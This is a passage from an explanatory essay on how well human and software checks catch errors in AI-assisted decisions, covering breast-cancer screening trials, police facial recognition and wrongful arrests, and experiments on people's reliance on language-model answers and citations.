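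The result for "AI alone" was calculated from the same examinations. Radiologists had read all of them, and no woman was cleared by AI alone. A radiologist also read every examination in MASAI. AJMC quotes Jessie Gommers, lead author of the trial's final report, as saying that the results might justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads and free them for other tasks, which is a more limited change than removing radiologists.

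If the AI cleared the nine tenths of examinations with lower scores by itself, the readings in MASAI would fall from 1,100 to 200 per 1,000 women. But this would remove the only person who could notice the cancers among those examinations that the AI had scored too low.

British results suggest that AI and people make partly different errors. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) applied Google's system to 115,973 old NHS mammograms. The system detected 25% of the interval cancers, which the usual readers had not caught. In a simulation, using it as the second reader cut reading time by 32% and raised the number of cancers found by 18%.

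### What sorting by risk can show

By the break-even calculation, a check is most worthwhile where an error is most likely, and in screening the difference can be large. Suppose 7 women in 1,000 have cancer, 6 of them among the 100 with the highest scores, and a second reader catches an additional 8% of the cancers in either group, as in the example with a correlation of 0.5. Catching one more cancer then takes about 210 second readings among the high scores and about 11,000 among the low scores. For every 1,000 women, a programme that drops the second reader for low scores saves 900 readings and misses 0.08 more cancers.

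MASAI supports this allocation but didn't test it in isolation. The AI sorted the examinations, marked suspicious spots, showed the reader a score and triggered recalls for the riskiest 1%. Any of these could explain the additional cancers detected. No group had both two readers and AI for every examination, so the trial can't show how many more cancers a second reader would have found.

The trial also does not show that one check is enough for low-risk cases, because both a radiologist and the AI assessed each of those women's mammograms. The AI replaced the second radiologist for most women, while the riskiest tenth had two radiologists and the AI. The radiologists knew which examinations had no second human reader, and some may have read those more carefully as a result.

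The sorting depends on scores meaning the same thing from one set of examinations to the next. When researchers in the NHS study ran Google's system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to reset its thresholds because the new examinations differed enough from the old ones. If a top score meant for 10% of women went to only 5%, half of the planned second readings would not happen, and no radiologist could detect the error from a single examination.

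A screening programme can discover such a mistake because missed cancers eventually cause symptoms or show up at the next round. But the researchers needed two years of follow-up on 106,000 women to find 175 interval cancers, and the margin of error was still wide. An organisation that handles a few thousand cases a year, or never learns which of its accepted answers were wrong, could not tell whether its low-risk group was really low-risk.

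Hospitals in the United States had this problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of life-threatening reactions to infection. Hundreds of them used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Staff saw its alerts one patient at a time, and the alerts did not show them the patients it had not flagged. Sánchez recounts that researchers later compared its output with the records of 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases.

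## Facial recognition in policing: the rule that a match is not enough

When police search a database for a suspect's face, the software returns people who look like the suspect, and some or all of them had nothing to do with the crime. Many police departments therefore forbid officers to arrest anyone on a match alone. Like Skitka's must-verify instruction, this written rule requires a second source, but officers often break it. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined detailed records from 23 US departments and found that 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime.

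### A list of similar faces

A search starts with a picture of an unidentified person, often a still from a security camera. The software compares the face with every photograph in a database, usually of people police have arrested. According to the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, the system then lists the most similar images, and an operator verifies a match before passing it to the investigating officers. The operator may have to choose from hundreds of candidates.

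Some face in the database will always be the most similar to the one in the picture, even if the culprit isn't in the database. In that case, every candidate the search returns is wrong, however good the software and the picture are.

A bigger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also includes more strangers who look like him. The UK's National Physical Laboratory measured this effect for live recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the software falsely matched 1 person in 57,000 when the watchlist had 1,800 faces and 1 in 5,700 when it had 18,000. False matches rose in proportion to the size of the watchlist, with about one for every 103 million pairs of faces in both tests.

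The UK's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records. At the same rate, a search for someone who isn't in it would produce at least one false match about 15% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because police use different software for these searches, and a blurred still could make false matches much more common. If the system always lists the closest faces, however weak the resemblance, every search for a culprit who isn't in the database returns false candidates.

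Nobody knows how often police facial recognition searches point to the wrong person. The Post reports that the software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but that no independent test has measured its accuracy as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches.

### Why the witness agrees with the computer

Police often check a match by showing a witness a line-up that includes the suspect's photograph. But the search selected the suspect for looking like the culprit, so even an innocent suspect will probably resemble the person the witness remembers. The line-up is therefore not a fully independent check, even though the witness's memory doesn't come from the camera or the software. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that police may in effect "trick" the witness into picking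 that person.

A witness's choice is good evidence only if witnesses pick guilty suspects much more often than innocent ones. Suppose they pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If police suspected an innocent man for a reason unrelated to his looks, such as a link to the stolen goods, witnesses might pick him 10% of the time. If a suspect had a 50% chance of being guilty before the line-up, being picked would then raise that chance to 86%. But if a facial recognition search found the innocent man because he looks like the culprit, witnesses might pick him 50% of the time, and being picked would raise the chance of guilt only to 55%.

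Wells's warning is an expert's judgement, and he gave the Post no figure for how often witnesses pick look-alikes. The true effect could be smaller than in this example, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

Officers who already believe the match can also influence the witness. In a case near St. Louis, detectives ran a blurry picture of a hooded man in a surgical mask, who had helped to beat up a security guard, through facial recognition software, and Christopher Gatlin was one of the results. The guard, who had a brain injury and remembered little, first rejected Gatlin's photograph and pointed to another man. He chose Gatlin after a detective asked him to imagine the men in stocking caps. Police had no other evidence. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. Prosecutors dropped the charges after a judge watched the recording of the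 line-up and excluded the identification.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Michigan's state police ran a still from the shop's video through their facial recognition software, and an examiner, Jennifer Coulson, picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of results. She later testified that his lips, cheeks and facial hair growth had all matched. The news site BridgeDetroit reports that a Shinola employee then chose Williams from six photographs. The employee was not there during the theft and had seen the thief only on video.

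Police arrested Williams in January 2020, and prosecutors dropped the case that month. The software, the examiner and the employee had all pointed to him, but all from the same footage. If the thief looked like Williams on camera, all three were likely to make the same mistake. Nobody had established that Williams was near the shop that day.

Detroit police began using facial recognition in 2016 but had no specific directive with protections until September 2019, according to a review by the Detroit Police Department (2024). The department concluded that the later policy would have prevented the arrest if it had been in force from the start.

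The 2019 version of Detroit's rule probably would not have been enough. It already treated a match as only a lead and barred officers from using one as the sole basis for an arrest. Yet in February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a robbery and carjacking she had not committed. According to ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, every wrongful arrest in Detroit that involved the technology resulted from a line-up based on a facial recognition lead. The witness's choice from the line-up counted as evidence beyond the match, so the 2019 rule allowed the arrest even though the choice added very little.

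### What Detroit police now need

Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and binding rules. The settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), sets conditions at four stages.

| Stage | What police need |
|---|---|
| Search | A usable still image, and reasonable suspicion that a search will help to solve a violent crime or a serious home invasion |
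| Lead | Agreement from two examiners and a supervisor |
| Photo line-up | A supervisor's confirmation that reliable evidence, apart from the match, links the suspect to the crime |
| Arrest or warrant request | Independent, reliable evidence beyond the match and the line-up, and written approval from two commanding officers |

The last row closes the gap in the 2019 policy, because a match and a witness's choice together are no longer enough. The directive's examples of other evidence include phone data, DNA, a timeline and eyewitness testimony. Testimony could be an independent source if, for example, the witness recognised a neighbour, but not if the witness only picked a face that the software had found.

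Other rules apply to the line-up. Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view it, which would have excluded the Shinola employee. The officer who shows the photographs must not know which one shows the suspect, must present them one at a time, and must not mention facial recognition. The line-up may not include the photograph of the suspect that the search returned.

Requiring other evidence before a line-up protects people against whom police have only a software match, but it does not make the witness's choice much more informative. A suspect the software found will still look like the culprit, whatever else police have learned about him. In the example above, other evidence might raise the chance of guilt from 50% to 80% before the line-up, and the witness's choice would then raise it only to 83%, so nearly all of the protection comes from the other evidence.

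Examiners also have to report any edits to the picture, anything that makes it less reliable, and how many other photographs of the matched person the database holds. That number could expose a weak match. If the database has six photographs of a man and only one ranks high, the low ranks of the other five are a reason to doubt that he is the culprit.

The department's Civil Rights Division had 180 days to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or a warrant followed a facial recognition lead. The auditors had to establish whether police had used a line-up in each case and what independent evidence police had. If there was none, the department had to notify the prosecutor. In 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but could not immediately supply a summary of its findings.

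The federal court can enforce the settlement until June 2028, and the department may not propose weaker rules before then. An officer who violates the facial recognition policy faces dismissal.

### State laws and the European two-person rule

Several US states have put a simpler rule into law. Washington State in 2020, Alabama in 2022 and Maryland in 2024 barred police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the level of evidence that an arrest requires. Maryland lets a match count only alongside evidence that police obtained independently. By 2026 at least 15 states restricted or regulated facial recognition, according to BridgeDetroit, although many of these laws cover other matters, such as telling defendants about a search.

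A law that uses only the phrase "sole basis" has the same gap as Detroit's 2019 policy. Officers could argue that a line-up is a second basis, and a court would have to decide. Under Maryland's wording, the defence could argue more strongly that the line-up doesn't count, because police would not have put the suspect in it without the match.

The European Union's AI Act requires additional people to check a match, but not additional evidence. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people by comparing them with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Users of such a system may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it.

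This requirement does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police are therefore exempt only if legislators exempt them. Article 26(10) separately bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a search of recorded images. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

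Two people comparing the same two photographs can catch some of each other's slips, but they will tend to make the same mistakes, as two radiologists reading the same mammogram do. The problem may be worse with faces, because the search has already removed most of the people who are easy to tell apart from the culprit. The Post notes that people are not very good at telling similar unfamiliar faces apart.

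The ranking can also mislead both people in the same way. In a 2012 study that the Post describes, fingerprint examiners were more likely to make a false match with a print at the top of a computer's list. Two examiners would be more independent if each saw the candidates in a different random order and chose without knowing the other's choice. Article 14(5) requires separate verification but does not specify the order of the list.

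Checking a facial recognition match establishes at most who is in the picture, and police also need evidence that this person committed the crime. In July 2024, Miami police arrested Jason Vernau for cashing a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after the software correctly identified him in a bank video. But a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque on the same day. He spent three days in jail. Having two examiners verify the match would not have helped, because the match was correct. Checking the time of the transaction would have exposed the mistake.

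### How often officers follow the rules

The Post identified 75 US departments that used facial recognition, of which 40 shared records of cases that had led to arrests. The records of 17 were too vague to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 had made at least one arrest without other evidence. These figures count departments, not arrests, so they don't show how often a typical officer breaks the rule. Departments that keep and release detailed records may also be more careful than the rest.

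Police can arrest the right person even when they have no evidence beyond a facial recognition match. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests. One of the four people pleaded guilty to theft, and the other cases were pending when the Post wrote. However, a guilty plea is not firm proof that the match was right. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told ABC News that people charged after a match and a line-up often face heavy pressure to plead guilty (*Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*).

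The Post knew of eight people whom US police had wrongfully arrested after a match, and said that police could probably have ruled most of them out by checking alibis, tattoos or evidence from the scene. The ACLU counts at least 14, according to a 2026 BridgeDetroit article. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* includes two of the more recent cases: US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps in July 2025 on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, and police in Orlando arrested Beau Burgess the following month. These counts are minimums because police seldom disclose that they used facial recognition.

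Some departments could not detect violations because they did not record enough about their searches. Los Angeles police ran nearly 2,000 searches in 2021, and about 55% produced a match. The Los Angeles Times article *LAPD doesn't fully track its use of facial recognition, report finds* (2022) reports that the form officers filled in had no place for the outcome or for corroborating evidence. The inspector general could not tell whether anyone had made an arrest on a match alone.

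British police make more than 300,000 retrospective facial recognition searches a year. The policing inspectorate found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. Some officers may therefore break the rule because they don't know it, and training could help with that. In a Home Office survey, nearly two thirds of national database users could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year.

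The audits meant to catch such failures are also patchy. Forces in England and Wales must audit 1% of their search records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that two forces audited the correct number and ten audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who could not access the national database, and 22 submitted an incomplete return or none. These groups account for all 43 forces, so only 12 (28%) demonstrably audited enough.

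The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) gives figures that look much better: nine searches, one lead and no violations for the year up to 28 December. But the department counts its own violations, and with only one lead, officers had hardly any opportunity to make an arrest without other evidence. Detroit police now use the technology very little, and the figures don't show whether officers would follow the rules if they had a convincing match.

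### What police gain from a search

The main benefit of facial recognition is speed. In HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, Inspector Kathryn Stone says officers get results in seconds and no longer have to compare images by hand. The inspectorate adds that searches have reduced the need to circulate suspects' pictures in the media. This spares some people publicity, including those who turn out to be innocent.

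It is much less clear how many extra crimes police solve. The same inspectorate found that forces "couldn't clearly show performance improvements", and it regards the lack of data as a sign that police may not be using the tool to its full potential. Cheshire police use searches to identify thieves, a practice that the College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025) labels "Untested".

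Two researchers affiliated with Georgia State University have argued that homicide rates fell significantly in US places where police use facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police sued over alleged facial recognition use in another wrongful arrest*. This matters because preventing a death would count for far more than a few hours of an investigator's time. But departments that buy the software may also have more money or be changing in other ways, which could explain some of the fall.

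In 2023 Detroit's police chief, James White, said that facial recognition had helped to identify and arrest 16 murder suspects that year, BridgeDetroit reported. If those arrests were right and depended on the searches, the new rules may leave some murder suspects uncaught. Searches fell from about 100 in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025, which the police attribute to the stricter policy. Possible matches fell from about 69 in 2020 (60% of 115 requests) to one in 2025.

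How much Detroit has lost depends on how many of those matches led police to the right person, but the department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often searches led to arrests or convictions. White's 16 cases also don't show how many suspects police would have found by other means.

In most cases that reach court, looking for other evidence adds little work, because prosecutors need it anyway. Even if all of the work were extra, it could easily be worthwhile. If corroborating a lead took 20 hours at $75 an hour, it would cost $1,500. Detroit's payment to Williams would cover 200 leads at that rate, so the city would break even if corroboration prevented one such settlement per 200 leads, without counting the harm to the person in jail.

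A more serious drawback of the rule is that a guilty person stays free when the match is right but police can't find other evidence. The rule need not prevent convictions when other evidence is plentiful. Federal investigators of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 used facial recognition along with phone locations and social media posts, and their work led to more than 1,200 convictions. A street robbery with one poor video and no phone data is much harder to solve, and a false match is also hardest to detect in this kind of case.

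### From a written rule to a lock

Detroit's settlement is stronger than an instruction to verify a match, because an investigator needs other people's consent. The unit that runs the searches must reject unsuitable requests, and two commanders must approve an arrest. These steps work only if the people responsible refuse when evidence is missing. If a commander signs without reading the file, that approval protects no better than a written instruction.

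New York police policy requires a second examiner and a supervisor to review candidate matches before investigators receive them. Yet about 33% of the Intelligence Division's searches in 2024 and 2025 carried a note that no supervisor had reviewed them, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*. The city's watchdog found the written requirements ambiguous, so not all of these were clear violations. But the system recorded the missing review and let the search continue. A software lock would have stopped it.

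New York police have since moved requests into a central case management system, and the British inspectorate praised FaceReveal, a program West Yorkshire Police use to manage and analyse searches. Such systems make violations easier to find afterwards. Biometric Update does not describe either system as blocking an arrest request until an officer has recorded other evidence, and neither Detroit's settlement nor the inspectorate's published summary requires software to do so.

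Software could enforce some of the steps. It could withhold a candidate's name until two examiners had separately chosen the same face, or block a warrant request until the officer had attached evidence. It could not easily determine whether that evidence was independent. Detroit's paper form has a box for "Witness Statements", which an officer could tick after a line-up where the witness merely picked the face the software had found. A program that only checks for a tick or an attachment would accept this, but a commander who knows why such line-ups mislead could reject it.

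The British police's national database does not report facial matches below a set similarity threshold. This control applies to every user without needing their cooperation, but a single decision can weaken it. After tests in 2024 showed that the algorithm produced more false matches for some demographic groups, police leaders raised the threshold, which reduced both false and correct matches. They told chief constables about the change in November, then lowered the threshold again later that month because officers complained.

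Officers can also get around restrictions on facial recognition by using someone else's system. *Arrested by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the Post's reporting, describes how police in Austin and San Francisco avoided local bans by asking neighbouring agencies to run searches. In New York, a judge found that an investigator had clearly violated police policy by having a fire department official run a search with Clearview AI, a commercial program. Detroit's rules address part of this problem because they apply to every arrest that follows a facial recognition lead, so officers still need other evidence when another agency runs the search.

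## Answers from language models and the checking of sources

Police rules are meant to add a second source to a face match. An ordinary web search already offers several sources, because people can open the listed pages and compare them. A language model does the comparing itself and gives a single answer, sometimes with links. In an experiment on choosing cars, people needed half as much time with a language model as with a search engine. But when the model tended to get a figure wrong, 47% of its users chose the right car, compared with 93% of people using a search engine.

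People can also see who published each result in a list, and whether the results agree, before they open any of them. A language model's answer hides most of this, so a figure from a manufacturer can look the same as one from a carelessly written blog.

### Choosing between two cars

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had 90 people choose cars for an imaginary delivery business in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), which first appeared in 2023 as *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. For each of five pairs of SUVs, participants looked for the one with more cargo space (with the seats folded down) relative to its length. Some used a search engine that returned links, and the others used a tool built on the language model GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences without links.

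The model usually gave the right figures for the first four pairs. The fifth pair included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the seats up.

| Result | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per comparison | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Queries per comparison | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choice, first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice, fifth pair | 93% | 47% |
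| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

For the fifth pair, 27 of the 51 people with the model ended up with a wrong answer from it. All 27 followed it, whereas Skitka's students, who had gauges on the same screen, followed 65% of their aid's wrong directives. The other 24 people with the model chose correctly because it had given them the right figures. Most people who asked only once and got a wrong answer had pasted in the question unchanged, while people who put it in their own words tended to get a right answer. All 11 people who asked at least four questions got the right figures.

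The two groups rated their tools as equally reliable, so people with the model had apparently not noticed its mistake.

The published statistics imply that only 29 people made the fifth comparison with the search engine. If impatient people gave up on the slower tool, its figure of 93% correct is too high. But even if ten people dropped out and all would have chosen the wrong car, the figure would still be 69%.

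Whether the model is worth using depends on how often it makes such mistakes. Suppose one comparison in 20 is like the fifth. Over 100 comparisons, people using the model would save three hours and make about 2.3 more wrong choices, or 78 minutes saved per additional wrong choice. That could be worthwhile for someone buying a kettle, but it isn't for someone buying a car.

### Colouring the doubtful figures

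In a second experiment, with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether colours could show users which figures to check. The tool coloured a figure red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. One group saw only the red, another also saw the other figures in green, and a third saw no colours. On the comparison where the model was likely to be wrong, 26% of people without colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those shown only red and 58% of those shown both colours.

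The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who had put the whole comparison into one question, 15 of 31 with colours asked a useful follow-up question on the difficult pair, compared with 2 of 19 without. On the easier pair before it, 5 of 24 people with colours asked one.

However, the experiment made both the colours and the follow-up questions unusually reliable. The researchers chose a comparison where the model's mistakes came with low confidence, and they gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first about that pair, so anyone who asked again could expect the right figures. Outside the experiment, a model may give a wrong answer with high confidence, and asking it again is not an independent check because it can repeat the mistake.

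*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of answers reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers.

The eight chatbot users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about what "confidence" means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to check it herself.

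In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and information about sources slightly changed how people perceived a chatbot's answer. The effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Because the experiment measured perceptions, it can't show whether the labels led anyone to check more or decide better.

### Links that most people don't open

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether links help people judge an answer. Each of 308 people answered eight difficult questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional model called Theta answered half of them correctly. Each of its answers appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both an explanation and links. The links were real and relevant, and the pages they led to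 were mostly accurate.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Links made people agree less often with wrong answers and showed no sign of making them reject right ones. Cognitive forcing functions had done worse in the meal experiment, probably because, unlike links, they gave people no new evidence.

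People made the fewest mistakes on wrong answers when the model gave links without an explanation, but they also rejected more right answers than when it gave both. At these rates, leaving out the explanation improves accuracy only if the model is wrong more than 43% of the time.

People opened a link in only 26% of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. They were no more likely to open a link when the answer was wrong.

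When the model's answer was wrong, people who opened a link got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Those who opened a link also spent about a minute longer per question. Some of the difference in accuracy may reflect who chose to click. Even the people who clicked scored below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

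Contradictions in an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers, but not much. One explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only three questions produced contradictions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

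Users of real chatbots also click on few references. In a test of several systems, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users interacted with references most in ChatGPT, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. Users were mostly very satisfied with the answers, even from systems with less accurate references.

Surveys vary on how often people check answers from language models. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one in which fewer than a third of users verified AI content, and another in which 66% of employees trusted a model's output without checking it. Most of the 1,000 American users in Warren and colleagues' survey said they verified answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking elsewhere or inspecting the sources. These results are compatible, because someone can check occasionally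 and still accept most answers unchecked. Recorded clicks are better evidence than surveys, because people can misremember whether they checked, as the pilots in Mosier's study may have done.

### Reading the evidence or an explanation of it

If people won't open links, the system can show them the linked text. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 people judge the truth of claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claim. The other four also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT, both the passages and the explanation, or two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.

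| What people saw with the claim | Correct, ChatGPT right | Correct, ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and 1.0 minute with the explanation. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation, because the explanation helped people more when ChatGPT was right but misled them when it was wrong. At these rates, the passages lead to better decisions only if ChatGPT is wrong on more than 30% of claims, compared with 22% here, or if accepting a false claim does much more harm than rejecting a true one.

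Showing people ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim reduced overreliance, but people then had to decide which argument was better, and the argument for a false claim could be convincing. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in career wins among baseball managers, one explanation correctly ranked him fifth and the other repeated that he was third. Showing both sides would be better than showing a single explanation only if the model were wrong more than 40% of the time.

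People shown both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim. Si and colleagues concluded that the combination was no better than passages alone, but with 16 people in each group, they could easily have missed a useful benefit. When ChatGPT was wrong, for example, adding passages to its explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 43%, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more.

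The passages and the explanation were also not independent, because ChatGPT had written the explanation from those ten passages. Its answers were right 80% of the time when the passages contained all the necessary evidence and 68% when they didn't. People who read the passages also did worse when evidence was missing. A fire warning and a gauge that share a faulty probe have a similar problem, but a careful reader may notice that a passage doesn't address the claim.

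*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with a tool that uses AI to extract data from documents. People checked the tool's answers against the full source text, retrieved passages or a model's explanation. The explanations let people judge answers quickly but made them less likely to detect errors, and there were preliminary signs that this was worse for complex answers. When a model explains its own answer, a reader can finish sooner without having checked anything outside the model.

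### Why the model's own links are weak evidence

A link gives the reader an outside source, but the system that wrote the answer usually chose the link too. The system may select pages that suit the question or the answer and leave out those that disagree. *LLMs might not be the future of search at least not yet*, an online forum post, describes a search for "beneficial effects of nicotine" that returned a list of benefits such as better mood and concentration. A reader who opened the links behind such an answer might find that they all agreed, without learning what other pages would have added.

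The system may also misstate what a page contains. The same post quotes a test of early AI search engines in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Those figures are a poor guide to present systems, but they do show that a citation can fail even when the sentence is true. A reader who checks a true sentence and finds no support for it has had a false alarm, and may stop checking after a few of these.

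Conversely, a real page can appear to confirm a mistake. If the model in the car experiment had linked to a page that listed the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, a hurried reader would have found the same number there as in the answer.

Language models sometimes cite sources that don't exist. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions the lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers would have discovered this if they had looked up the cases.

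Researchers are not much more careful. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 31 of 75 researchers who used AI said they came across invented references often or very often, yet 13 cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. The people interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) also tended to trust citations until something made them suspicious.

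Links can raise confidence even when people don't open them. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a 7-point scale, although they opened a link in only 28% of these cases. Several participants told Kim and colleagues that links made an answer seem more credible.

Other checking tools can have the same effect. *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025) describes a tool that let users see sources, request a second check and compare results. One user said that being able to compare results increased her trust even if the second check wasn't available. The study presents greater trust as a success, but it is an improvement only if the answers are reliable or people use these functions.

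### Cheaper checks and compulsory ones

A designer who wants more checking can make each check quicker, which lowers the cost *c* in the break-even calculation. The designer can also require users to check, which leaves *c* unchanged but removes the choice to skip.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and that checking a wrong answer reveals the mistake half the time. Opening a link and reading the page takes a minute, and reading a quoted passage beside the claim takes 10 seconds. When checking is optional, users open 12% of the links, as they do with ChatGPT, or read half of the passages.

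| Design | Total checking time | Mistakes found | Time per mistake found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link, optional | 2 hours | 3 | 40 minutes |
| Link, compulsory | 16.7 hours | 25 | 40 minutes |
| Passage, optional | 1.4 hours | 12 or 13 | 7 minutes |
| Passage, compulsory | 2.8 hours | 25 | 7 minutes |

When a check is required, people find more mistakes, but each mistake takes as long to find as before. The table also overstates the benefit of the requirement, because it assumes that people who have to read a page do so as carefully as those who want to. It may also overstate how much the quoted passages help, since a short quotation can leave out the context that would expose a mistake.

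Marking doubtful claims leaves the time per check unchanged but directs people to check the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Users' own confidence may be another useful signal. In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024), participants followed a model's wrong labels but felt less confident when they did so. A system could ask users how sure they are and offer a passage to those who are unsure. This would work less well with people like Si and colleagues' participants, who were generally confident in their wrong judgements.

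*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) combines an easier check with a compulsory step. The system answers questions about food and health from a database of facts that software extracted from over 155,000 scientific papers. The answer may misrepresent the facts retrieved, the search may retrieve the wrong facts, or the database may be wrong.

In an initial study, five students used an ordinary chat window with the retrieved facts in tables beside it. If a student asked why spinach is good for gout, for example, the system might look up gout but overlook spinach, and the only sign of the omission would be a missing row. The students tended to stick with the answer they read first and to trust the tables too readily.

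VArify makes users wait for the answer until it has shown them the evidence. They can also trace a fact to the sentence it came from, correct a faulty search and have the system answer again. Tracing makes checking easier but is optional.

Six people with experience in food science tried the system. They inspected evidence before seeing the answer and traced some discrepancies to the search or the database. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they caught more mistakes than they would have with tables, or how much time the delay added.

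Designs that seem sensible often fail when researchers test them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. They classed the designs' effect as positive in 7 studies, negative in 5 and not explicit in 6.

VArify's users also couldn't verify information that was missing from both the search and their own knowledge. Tracing within a system can't reveal a fact that the system never retrieved, so the user has to look outside it, which takes longer. In the car experiment, someone who asked the model and then repeated the comparison with the search engine would need about 5 minutes, compared with 3.4 minutes for the search engine alone. Users could repeat about half of their comparisons before they lost all the time the model had saved. Looking up a single doubtful figure,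 such as the 4Runner's cargo space, would use up much less of that time.
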